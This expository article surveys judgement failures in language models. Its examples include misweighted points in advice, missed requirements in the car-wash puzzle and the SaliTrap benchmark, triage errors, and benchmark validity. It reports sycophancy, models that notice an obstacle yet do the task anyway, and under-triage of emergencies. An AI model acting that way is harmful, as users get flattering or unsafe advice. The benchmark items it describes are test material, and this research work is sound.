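# Judgement failures in language models: misjudged priority, unsuitable advice and questions not asked

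## What counts as a failure of judgement

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. They answer many hard technical questions correctly, and they also give some poor advice in cases where they have all the general knowledge that good advice would take. The fault then lies in judgement, which in a plain working sense means deciding what matters, what suits and what is still unknown in a particular case, where no stated rule settles it. (Philosophers have fuller accounts of the word, which set judgement apart from knowledge and from rule-following.)

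In an invented example of poor judgement, someone types, "My father is moving in next month. How should I change the house?" The assistant suggests twelve alterations: a stairlift, a banister, grab rails, a walk-in shower, a bath lift, a raised toilet seat, non-slip flooring, wider doorways, lower kitchen worktops, a ramp, outside lights and a door-entry intercom. Each gets a heading and two sentences. The assistant never asks how well the father walks or who owns the home. It may be a rented flat, since people call almost anywhere they live "the house".

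None of the twelve items on the assistant's list is foolish in itself, and ten appear in *Home adaptations*, a guidance page from the NHS, the British health service. But the assistant made its list without the assessment that the page says comes before any recommendation. An occupational therapist, whose job is to help people manage everyday tasks, visits the home, usually for an hour or more, asks questions and walks round with the person to see what they struggle with. Brent Council, a London local authority, tells residents that its therapists consider the person's needs, whether they rent or own, and whether the home's layout and structure are suitable.

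### Four failures in one reply

The reply gives its points the wrong weight. The father cannot climb to the only bathroom, which should decide where he sleeps and what the family pays for first, yet the intercom gets as much space as the shower. A point's importance is how much it should affect what the reader does, given the reader's purpose. Its salience is how much attention or space it gets, whether or not it deserves it. The reply gives all twelve alterations the same salience, though they differ greatly in importance.

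Poor judgement also includes overlooking requirements, which a plan must meet whatever its other merits. A stairlift is no use in a flat on one floor, for example. A tenant would also need consent to install one. The disability charity Scope warns in *Tell your local council you need home adaptations* that changes made without the landlord's written permission could break the tenancy agreement. The best-known example of this failure comes from Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026). *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* describes a user who wants a car washed at a place 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Models recommended walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there to be washed.

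Suppose, though, that the family owns a two-storey house with a staircase that will take the lift. The recommendation is now possible but may still be unsuitable, since the father may be sixty and a keen hill-walker. Suitability is the fit between an action and the purpose, role, norms and circumstances of the person it is for, and it comes in degrees. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) distinguish clear errors from reasonable trade-offs using the example of a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000, will take an SUV or a minivan, and would like low running costs. Recommending a five-seat car is a clear error, but choosing one adequate minivan over another may be a reasonable trade-off, and several answers can be good.

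Finally, the assistant did not ask for information it needed. The request leaves out how mobile the father is and who owns the home, and the right answer depends on both. Hallak and colleagues describe a closely similar case, in which a car buyer mentions harsh winters. The remark is a reason to ask about driving in snow, but it does not make four-wheel drive a firm requirement. The father's arrival was likewise a reason to ask about stairs, but the assistant treated it as proof that he cannot manage them.

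These failures are easier to tell apart when the request gives more detail. If the user had written that the father uses a wheelchair and that the family rents a flat on one floor, no information would be missing, and recommending the stairlift would mean overlooking a stated requirement. If the reply to that message had put the ramp ninth, after the outside lights, only the weighting would be wrong. Asking a question does not by itself prevent bad advice, since an assistant can ask the right question, receive a clear answer and still recommend the stairlift.

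Hallak and colleagues use a finer division. They break product advice into steps (extracting the facts, adding beliefs, forming requirements and preferences, listing candidates, filtering them, ranking what is left) and define 19 ways in which the steps can fail. In one of these, the model correctly extracts the six-seat requirement from the request but writes down a minimum of five when it forms its own list of requirements, before it lists or filters any cars. Such a scheme is useful to developers because stopping a model from turning "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only" is a different job from fixing a model that notes six seats and picks a five-seat car.

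### Ignorance, invented facts and flattery

Other faults can produce similar replies. For example, a model might recommend the stairlift because it doesn't know that tenants need permission for building work. Asking it about the rule directly would show whether it knows. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) includes a check of this kind in a medical test. It tests each model only on clinical scoring systems that the model explains correctly, then withholds some of the patient's information to see whether the model can tell if a conclusion is still possible. Recent models failed at this despite knowing the scoring systems. Wu and colleagues revisited cases where a model had noticed the obstacle but complied with the request anyway, and found that the model could often state the relevant common sense when the original task was removed. This result is limited because a model that noticed the obstacle had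 already shown some of that knowledge, and it doesn't show how much the models knew when they noticed nothing.

The strongest models of late 2026 are unlikely to lack general knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that leading systems pass professional licensing examinations in law and medicine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A system that can do this surely knows that stairlifts are fitted to stairs. Missing knowledge is therefore seldom the whole explanation of bad advice. The one large exception is knowledge of the user's own circumstances, such as who owns the house, which training cannot supply.

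Hallucination is the usual name for invented facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treats them as a special case of the errors that models make. The assistant would be hallucinating if it wrote, "Your council will cover all of this through its Parents at Home Grant", and no such grant existed. But every sentence in the list of twelve alterations can be true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) says that a model hallucinates when its output implies claims that are false according to a chosen reference picture of the world, and that other errors can arise even when the model's own picture is correct. The distinction is not always clear, because "Fit a stairlift" implies that there are stairs. If the reference picture includes the user's flat, the overlooked requirement also begins to look like a false claim. In practice,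 invented facts and overlooked requirements need different remedies, since looking up a grant can show that it was invented, but no reference work will show that the flat has one floor.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the longer history of definitions of sycophancy, or flattery of the user. The popular definition, from Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) widens it to any affirmation of a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image in place of independent reasoning or due correction, even where no fact is wrong. Warmth and politeness alone do not qualify. For example, a sycophantic assistant, told that the father will sleep in the attic at the top of a ladder, replies that he will love the view. In the original request the user expressed no opinion for the assistant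 to endorse, so flattery in this sense cannot explain the bad list. Ajeya Cotra's older description comes closer. She wrote in 2021 of sycophants who "satisfy the letter of your instructions" whatever the long-term consequences, and a list of twelve changes to a house does answer the question as literally asked.

### How developers make an assistant

Language models are developed in two main stages, and both affect the advice they give. In the first, pretraining, developers train a neural network, a web of simple processing units with adjustable connections, on an immense collection of text. The network predicts the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.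 The resulting base model has learned a great deal about houses, fathers and tenancy law. It can continue a letter about a father moving in, but pretraining doesn't teach it that it should answer one.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, such as demonstrations of good replies, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Sometimes people compare replies, and training rewards the kind they prefer. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the answer and issue the reward. No program can check in the same way whether a family should hold off buying a stairlift, so training for advice relies on people's ratings or a substitute for them. What those ratings encourage bears on the causes of bad judgement. Many models also learn in post-training to write out intermediate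 steps, a "chain of thought", before answering.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools as well as writing replies. Developers connect the model to a web browser, a memory or a computer's controls, and add software that lets it make plans and carry them out. Given the moving-in request and a bank card, an agent might order the stairlift, pay the deposit and book the fitter. The report notes that people have less chance to step in before an agent's failure does harm. A user who is only given a list of twelve alterations has time to remember the landlord, but may remember too late if an agent has already paid the deposit.

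### What a test can and cannot show

Researchers measure these failures with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. A benchmark can show that a failure occurs, and it lets researchers compare models, or versions of one model, on the same questions. But this does not establish that the score measures the ability named in the benchmark's title, a property researchers call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on this point and warned that weak links between tasks and what they are supposed to measure lead to poorly supported scientific claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness afterwards.

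Judgement is harder to score than arithmetic because there is often no single right answer. Hallak and colleagues compared the recommendations of seven models with the products that people had named in online replies to the same requests. Agreement was only 14.7 to 27.4 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of product, even when a match with any of the named products counted. Low agreement does not by itself show that the models failed, because the people may have been wrong. The researchers then showed six models their own car recommendation beside one from the online replies, without saying where either came from. The models consistently preferred the other car in only 1.9 to 6.5 per cent of the disagreements. This does not vindicate the models, which may simply favour their own choices whether or not those are better, and the smallest model chose whichever car came first in about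 a quarter of the trials. Checking the cars against the request gives better evidence, but there is little of it. Among 3,129 answers to buyers who had specified a drivetrain or transmission, the researchers could confirm that 356 met the requirement and 34 broke it, but they could not tell either way for nearly all the rest.

Many tests of judgement also consist of questions chosen because models get them wrong, so they cannot measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A model that answers 999 of every 1,000 everyday questions well would fail about a thousand out of a million. It would score zero on a test of only those thousand if it gave the same answers again. Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that such a test can be built for any model that makes errors, and for a careful human, who will sometimes disagree with the majority answer. He calls absolute scores on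 such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

Selection also distorts tests in other ways. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that it can remove skills that the task requires and the model has already mastered. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering questions against stronger models lowered the scores of every model tested and, on two well-known collections, greatly distorted their ranking.

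The car-wash study included only questions that had produced a failure. When a strong model saw through a naturally worded question, the procedure rewrote it to hide the obstacle better. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of the resulting 1,145 items. This is good evidence that the weakness exists and persists in capable models. The figure does not measure how often everyday advice misses a basic requirement, and Wu and colleagues state that they did not design the test to estimate that. An estimate would need a fair sample of real requests and the facts that users left out, but those facts are seldom in the record of the conversation.

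A test made of questions that earlier models failed can also turn out easy for later ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) included a question only if at least one model in a trial group failed it at least once. Most of the 18 models then evaluated came out after the questions had been collected, and the top five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right on all four tries at each of four closely related questions, so models that plainly have the ability still slip occasionally. Most of the slips have little to do with judgement, since 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The errors most like the car wash example made up 8 per cent. In these, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail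 that changed the answer.

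## Ranking points by importance

The list of twelve alterations for the father's house gave every item the same space. Language models are often criticised for treating all points as equally important. This criticism is hard to check as stated, because a reply can give its points different amounts of space and still weight them badly.

Suppose someone asks for comments on a plan to open a café. An expert finds five faults: the lease forbids cooking on the premises, the sales forecast assumes a full room all day, the budget has nothing for repairs, the logo is hard to read, and the menu has typing errors. Asked how much each should count in the owner's decision, the expert says 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. Two assistants find the same five faults and divide their words between them like this:

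| | Lease | Forecast | Repairs | Logo | Typing errors | Distance from expert | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's weights | 60% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.67 |
| Reply A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 2.32 |
| Reply B | 20% | 60% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.40 | 1.67 |

The distance is half the sum of the differences between a reply's shares and the expert's, which equals the share of words that would have to move from one fault to another for the two to match. Reply A is off by 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 percentage points, and reply B by 40 and 40. Both sets add up to 80, so both distances are 0.40. Entropy measures how evenly the words are spread. It is the sum of each share multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse. The maximum for five faults is 2.32 bits, which reply A reaches. Reply B has the same entropy as the expert because it uses the same five shares,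 with two of them swapped.

Only reply A is flat, although both replies are equally far from the expert, so evidence that a model disagrees with experts about importance does not show that it treats all points alike. The two replies also do different harm. An owner who knows something about leases can still pick out the fatal fault from reply A, but an owner who follows reply B will rework the forecast for a café that cannot cook. A measure based only on rank order would barely reflect this harm, because reply B reverses just one of the nine pairs of faults that the expert ranks, even though that pair matters most.

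*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) cites work by Shin and colleagues, who described the focus of a scientific paper's review as a distribution over a fixed list of topics and compared language models' distributions with people's.

An assistant can show how important a point is through selection (whether to include it), order (where to put it) and emphasis (how much space or force to give it). These signals can conflict. An assistant might mention the lease first but dismiss it in half a line, or explain it at length but only after the typing errors. Word counts are only a rough guide to emphasis, since "Call an ambulance" takes three words and a trivial point about tax may need a paragraph. Selection and order are easier to count, and most of the evidence concerns them.

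### Attention and position

Language models don't weigh all the words of their input equally, although this is a popular explanation of flat replies. Current models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in many layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism assigns weights that set how much each token draws on the others. The weights depend on the text and are seldom equal. When the model processes "ramp", for example, "wheelchair" may have a large weight and "the" a very small one.

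However, attention weights can be uneven for reasons unrelated to importance. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes a theoretical study by Xinyi Wu and three co-authors. Engineers commonly restrict attention with a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on those before it. More tokens can therefore draw on the opening words than on the closing ones. According to the analysis, this favours the start of the input even when the data contain no such bias, and adding layers strengthens the effect. Strengthening the links between nearby words can reduce the effect, though less so in models with many layers. Training data can also add their own bias.

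The group also tested how well models retrieved an answer from different places in a text. Models did best when the answer came at the beginning, worse as it approached the middle, and somewhat better again near the end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". A family that mentions the father's walking frame halfway through a long message might likewise get worse advice than one that opens with it, but this is a guess, since finding a stated answer is a different task from weighing one consideration against another. Attention weights govern how information moves inside the network and are not judgements of importance. A model may draw heavily on a phrase that never appears in its reply.

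### What models keep when space runs out

A model's priorities are easier to see in what it writes. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to summarise the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They assumed that as the word limit tightens, a model first drops what it treats as least important. The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.

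To measure what the summaries kept, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions that most documents of a given kind answer, such as what sort of patients took part in a trial. They took each answer from the full document, split it into single claims and checked how many of those claims each summary supported. In their example, the answer about the patients contains four claims. A 50-word summary keeps the one about the patients' disease but omits the three about its severity and symptoms, so it scores 25 per cent on that question.

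When GPT-4o summarised clinical trials, it was more likely to keep claims about a study's main focus than claims about its design. Its ten-word summaries kept on average 28 per cent of the former and 3 per cent of the latter. In 200-word summaries, the figures were 95 and 88 per cent. The gap nearly closed at 200 words because the abstracts averaged only 290, so the model had to leave out little and its choices revealed little about its priorities.

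Each model ranked the questions in almost the same order when the researchers repeated the summaries. Models from different developers broadly agreed, and newer and larger models produced rankings closer to GPT-4o-mini's. Two models from the same family did not reliably agree more than two from different families.

The models were much less reliable at reporting their own priorities. They rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5, and the rank correlation between these ratings and their own summaries averaged 0.33 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation) and never exceeded 0.56. One question was what significant statistical results a trial had reported. Three physicians each rated it 5, and one noted that it was the main outcome physicians look for. The models rated it 4.0, but the space they gave it in their summaries corresponded to only 2.5 on the same scale. A model could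 therefore recognize roughly how important a point was and still leave it out. Asking an assistant for the most important points may reveal little about how it will weight them when it writes.

The order of priority in the models' summaries agreed only weakly with the ratings of 18 experts, with an average rank correlation of 0.24 and 0.35 for the best model. The models' direct ratings did a little better, at 0.32 on average and 0.53 for GPT-4o. Part of the gap comes from disagreement among the experts, which limits how closely any model could match them. Their agreement with one another was 0.60 on meetings and 0.46 on clinical trials, but only 0.26 on computational linguistics and 0.16 on astrophysics. Still, Trienes and colleagues found that models agreed weakly with the experts on meetings and trials too, where the experts agreed more. The experts rated questions in the abstract and wrote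 no summaries, so the points people would select for a summary might differ from those they rate highly. The models date from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since.

### Criticism of scientific papers

A scientific journal's referees have to find a paper's faults and judge how much each one matters, so writing reviews is a demanding test for language models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' referees and the rest from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web.

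A scientist from the right subfield first decided whether each criticism was correct. The scientist then scored each correct criticism for significance: 2 if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it was marginal, like one about a typing error, and 0 if the review would be better without it. If a criticism scored at least 1, the scientist also judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. A criticism passed only if it scored 2 and had sufficient evidence.

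| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0 to 2) | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human referee is statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from that referee. The models made more mistakes than the referee, but their correct points were more important. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models gave every point equal weight.

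However, Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8, with one running to 72. The researchers call the limit a stricter bar for AI, but in one respect it seems to have helped the AI reviewers. A referee who adds a dozen small corrections to three serious objections lowers the average importance of their points, even if the author welcomes the corrections. A reviewer limited to five points has little room for minor ones. The study shows that strong models can pick out a few important points, but not how they would weight a list of thirty.

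About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review. These were correct about as often as the others, but a smaller share of the correct ones were rated highly significant (57.6 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent). Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21 per cent of the pairs compared, while two human reviewers did so in about 3 per cent. As with the summaries, models from different developers share many priorities, which limits what an author gains by consulting a second model.

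The averages were favourable, but the scientists' written comments also described weaknesses. Of 260 remarks on the weaknesses of AI reviews, 54 concerned criticisms that ignored the norms of a field and 46 concerned demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope. In one case, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis fully enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internal and do not normally publish it. Kim and colleagues list this overly critical stance on minor issues among the main weaknesses that human referees do not share.

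These comments are compatible with the high scores, because a model can choose mostly important points and still exaggerate some of the others. The comments show what kind of error occurs but not how often, because the scientists commented only when they wished to. Experts also disagree about severity. When two scientists scored the significance of the same criticism, they chose the same level only 59.9 per cent of the time. Severity therefore has to be compared separately from content. In an example from *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, two reviews complain of missing statistical tests, but one calls the fault major and the other calls it moderate. The paper counts this as a match on the point and a mismatch on its severity.

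*PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) scores how well reviews order their points by importance. It compares human reviews of 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences with reviews from five automated systems. For each paper, every flaw that any reviewer had raised was pooled, and a language model checked each one against the manuscript and labelled the valid ones critical or minor. A critical flaw counts 2 and a minor one 1, divided by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position in the review. The sum of these values is then divided by the total for the best possible order, so any review that puts all its critical flaws first scores 1.

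Human reviews averaged 0.975 and the automated systems between 0.967 and 0.984. These scores are close to the maximum of 1, which makes it unlikely that either kind of review habitually leaves its most serious objections until late. However, the measure penalises poor ordering only lightly. In the paper's worked example, a review that lists flaws in the order minor, critical, minor, critical scores 3.623 out of a possible 4.193, or 0.86. The worst order of those four flaws, with both minor ones first, would score 0.83. A review that raised only minor flaws would score 1. The scores also vary with the choice of judging model, and the researchers do not use them to rank reviewers.

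Reviews that put their points in a good order could still miss critical flaws or overemphasise minor points. Human reviews caught 31 per cent of the pooled critical flaws, and the automated systems caught between 20 and 64 per cent. One automated system, TreeReview, scored 0.977 for order but spent about 26 per cent of its effort on formatting and clarity.

### Lists with and without a limit

These findings suggest that models may rank points well when they have to choose among them, but give them similar weight when they can list everything. The shrinking summaries are consistent with this, since priorities that were clear at ten words had nearly disappeared at 200. The best further evidence comes from an automatic benchmark that Kim and colleagues built after their study. It uses a language model to judge criticisms by the scientists' three criteria.

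Limited to five criticisms per paper, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 4.73, of which 71.5 per cent passed. OpenAIReview, a public service that runs the same model without a limit, made an average of 18.64, of which 57.6 per cent passed. Although the longer reviews contained about four times as many criticisms, they covered only slightly more of the important ones that human referees had made (41.0 per cent, against 39.0 per cent), and about eight criticisms per review failed at least one criterion. The two systems also differ in design and instructions, so the lack of a limit may not explain these differences.

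GPT-5.4, by contrast, increased its average only from 3.60 criticisms to 7.35 when the researchers raised its limit from five to fifteen. The share that passed rose slightly, from 93.8 to 95.5 per cent, and coverage of the important human criticisms rose from 26.6 to 42.3 per cent. The tight limit had made this model leave out good points, and it did not pad when given more room. It had averaged fewer than five criticisms even under the lower limit, so the limit seems to have worked partly as a hint about the expected length.

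Free listing can also leave serious allegations untested. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) distinguishes major omissions, which are serious faults that a review misses, from major overcritique, which is serious allegations that it should have withdrawn or narrowed. Further searching reduces omissions but can add untested allegations. In the version of the reviews that aimed for the widest coverage, 96.3 per cent of the concerns had not yet been supported, narrowed or rejected. Untested concerns may be correct, but the author of the reviewed paper gets no help in telling which ones are. *More Criticism* proposes revising the existing list before adding to it.

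So the idea holds for some models and set-ups but not others, and it remains largely untested for emphasis. None of these comparisons recorded whether the nineteen criticisms in a long review got equal space, or whether the most serious one took up half of it. A direct test would have experts weight the points, as in the café example, and then measure one model's replies to the same request with and without a limit.

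### Urgency

In medicine, judging importance often means triage, which is deciding how soon a patient needs care. Under-triage may delay treatment that would save a life, and over-triage fills doctors' surgeries with people who could have stayed at home.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and examination findings. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks from friends or family about how serious the problem was. Each of the 960 resulting answers had to name one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

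When only one level was correct, the service chose it in 93.0 per cent of semi-urgent cases and 76.9 per cent of urgent ones, but in only 48.4 per cent of emergencies and 35.2 per cent of non-urgent cases. In 33 of 64 emergency answers it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In 83 of 128 non-urgent answers it recommended more care than the patient needed, although it sent none of these patients to an emergency department. This drift towards the middle is the closest triage equivalent of flat emphasis, because it treats every case as moderately urgent. The direction of the errors is weak evidence of such a drift, since an error at either end of a four-step scale can only go inwards. The higher error rates at the ends are stronger evidence, because random slips should affect the middle levels at least as much, where an answer can be too high or too low.

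The emergency figure comes from only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service never under-triaged. In the asthma answers, the service noticed a warning sign but gave it too little weight. It pointed out that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, called this an early sign of failing ventilation, and then discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

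Some of the over-triage looks more defensible. The service recommended too much care in 95.3 per cent of answers about non-urgent cases when it had no test results, and in 34.4 per cent when it had them. One of these patients had a sore throat, and the service recommended that someone check for a bacterial infection. An adviser who cannot examine the throat may reasonably recommend the same.

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticised the forced choice of a letter. They gave five models the same asthma case 25 times with the four lettered options and 25 times with freedom to answer in their own words. With letters, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In their own words, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.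 The forced choice produced the error in three of the five models, which is evidence against the idea that models rank well when forced to choose.

The reply doesn't show that the original study was wrong about ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to that service and tested general models instead. Two language models, with no clinician, judged what each free-text answer recommended. Such an answer can hedge in ways that a multiple-choice letter can't, for instance by advising an appointment tomorrow and the emergency department if breathing gets worse. Across all 17 of the reply's scenarios, patient-style messages with free-text answers raised accuracy only from 63.6 to 70.1 per cent. The results also depended on wording. On the original study's prompts, which included the letter choices, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so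 in only 7 of 16 answers on asthma and 9 of 16 on ketoacidosis.

Newer models still err in both directions, but less often. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 answers to respiratory questions from each of three systems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7 per cent and over-triaged 5.3 per cent. The figures were 9.3 and 6.7 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3 and 7.3 per cent for Grok 4.1. Under-triage was more common among the 50 high-risk answers from each system, at 8 per cent for ChatGPT, 16 per cent for Gemini and 22 per cent for Grok. The cases differ from those put to ChatGPT Health, so the lower rates do not measure progress between the two studies.

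Hospitals and housing services also have to rank people, because they cannot help everyone at once. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this task, using records of emergency patients and of homeless households in St Louis. The model chose which of two people should have priority, and its choices across many pairs were combined into a ranking. This method stops the model from giving everyone equal priority, because it must choose one person from each pair, but it can still go wrong.

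One fault is circularity, where a model may put Ann before Ben, Ben before Carla, and Carla before Ann, so that no ranking fits all three answers. The researchers counted these circular groups of three, divided the count by the largest number possible, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a coefficient. Thirty people can form at most 1,120 circular groups, so 112 would give a coefficient of 0.9. The other fault is instability, where repeating the whole procedure gives a different ranking. To measure it, the researchers counted the pairs of people that two rankings placed in the same order, subtracted the number placed in opposite orders, and divided by the total number of pairs.

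A Llama model had the fewest circular preferences on all four sets of records. A Qwen model gave the most stable rankings on all four but had the most circular preferences on three. A hospital that checked only whether a model gave the same ranking twice would have picked Qwen and missed its contradictions. All three models tested were small, with seven or eight billion adjustable connections, and much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the result is more useful for deciding how to test models than for judging what current systems can do.

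Neither measure shows whether the most urgent patient came first, since ranking patients alphabetically would score perfectly on both. Other evidence also gives reason not to treat consistency as a sign of sound judgement. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compared ten models and found that those which agreed more often with their own earlier output also repeated more of the clinical mistakes physicians had identified.

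## When stated details hide an unstated requirement

In February 2026, the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread across social media. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a Mastodon post of 15 February in which four chat assistants all recommended walking.

Later that month, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model ten times. Five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. The wrong answers cited savings in fuel and time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but then chose walking. A model can also choose driving without taking into account that the car has to be there. In a first trial, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In ten more trials, it gave the same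 argument but chose walking each time.

People also get the question wrong. Of 10,000 who had to choose between two buttons, 71.5 per cent correctly chose driving. GPT-5 was right about as often, seven times out of ten.

The wording of the question may matter a good deal. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll of 50 models, recorded 36 of 49 votes for walking. When Opper offered a choice between walking and taking "my car", all six models polled chose the car. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but the new wording does make the car part of the choice again.

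The original question is now a poor test because models have since learned the answer from the web, according to the researcher Marina Danilevsky in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. Variants are more informative. In July 2026 Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models correctly chose driving 46 per cent of the time. Across 16 questions of this type, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, while GPT-5.4 was right 47 per cent of the time.

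### Distance against purpose

The stated distance suggests comparing travel times. The purpose of the trip is also stated, but not what that purpose requires. Wu and colleagues use the term salience bias for letting a prominent detail, such as the distance, decide the answer while overlooking an unstated requirement of the task. The difficulty is related to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI and philosophy about which unstated facts a reasoner has to consider.

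Li and colleagues measured how the two considerations combine. They used seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network so that anyone can run it and read off its probabilities. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to a car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, and computed a score at each distance:

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

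A positive score favours walking. If a model treated taking the car as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the car-wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee-shop scores did, but were lower. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The errand's purpose had reduced the model's preference for walking, but walking was still more than 100 times as probable as driving. The model did not favour driving to the car wash until the distance reached 2 kilometres.

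One model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Its preference for walking was weak even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away (0.9), so the drop of about 2.5 when the destination became a car wash took it below zero. The same change lowered the preference in Qwen3-32B, which failed, by an average of 2.9. GPT-OSS-120B therefore passed without giving the purpose of the trip any more weight than Qwen3-32B did. These curves describe how the answers vary with the question, and Li and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism inside the network.

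### Traps with numbers in them

SaliTrap, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in July 2026, extends the idea to 1,145 items. Each item contains a user's message, one sentence stating the obstacle, a reference explanation, a list of the distracting numbers and a label for the kind of trap. The tested model receives only the message, which contains six distracting numbers on average.

| Kind of trap | Items | Example | Avoided by Claude Opus 4.7 | Avoided by GPT-5.5 |
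|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying 300 kg of sand in an open funnel | 30.3% | 52.8% |
| Environmental mismatch | 164 | Navigating by compass in a very strong magnetic field | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Temporal or physiological violation | 301 | Studying the day after tomorrow to raise the marks of a past exam | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| Rule mismatch | 485 | Paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens | 63.1% | 46.4% |

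The sand message gives the distance, the maximum load, the worker's walking pace and the charge per trip. The questions are how many trips the job needs, what they cost and how to schedule the staff. The answers can all be calculated, but the plan would fail because the sand would run out of the funnel.

A language model acting as judge gives each response one of five labels. A *strict pass* identifies the obstacle early and declines the task with a sound explanation. A *sycophantic compliance* response notes the obstacle early but does the task anyway. A *CoT hijacked* (chain of thought hijacked) response starts on the calculation and identifies the obstacle only later. A *hard fail* never mentions the obstacle, and a *refusal* declines the task without showing any understanding of why.

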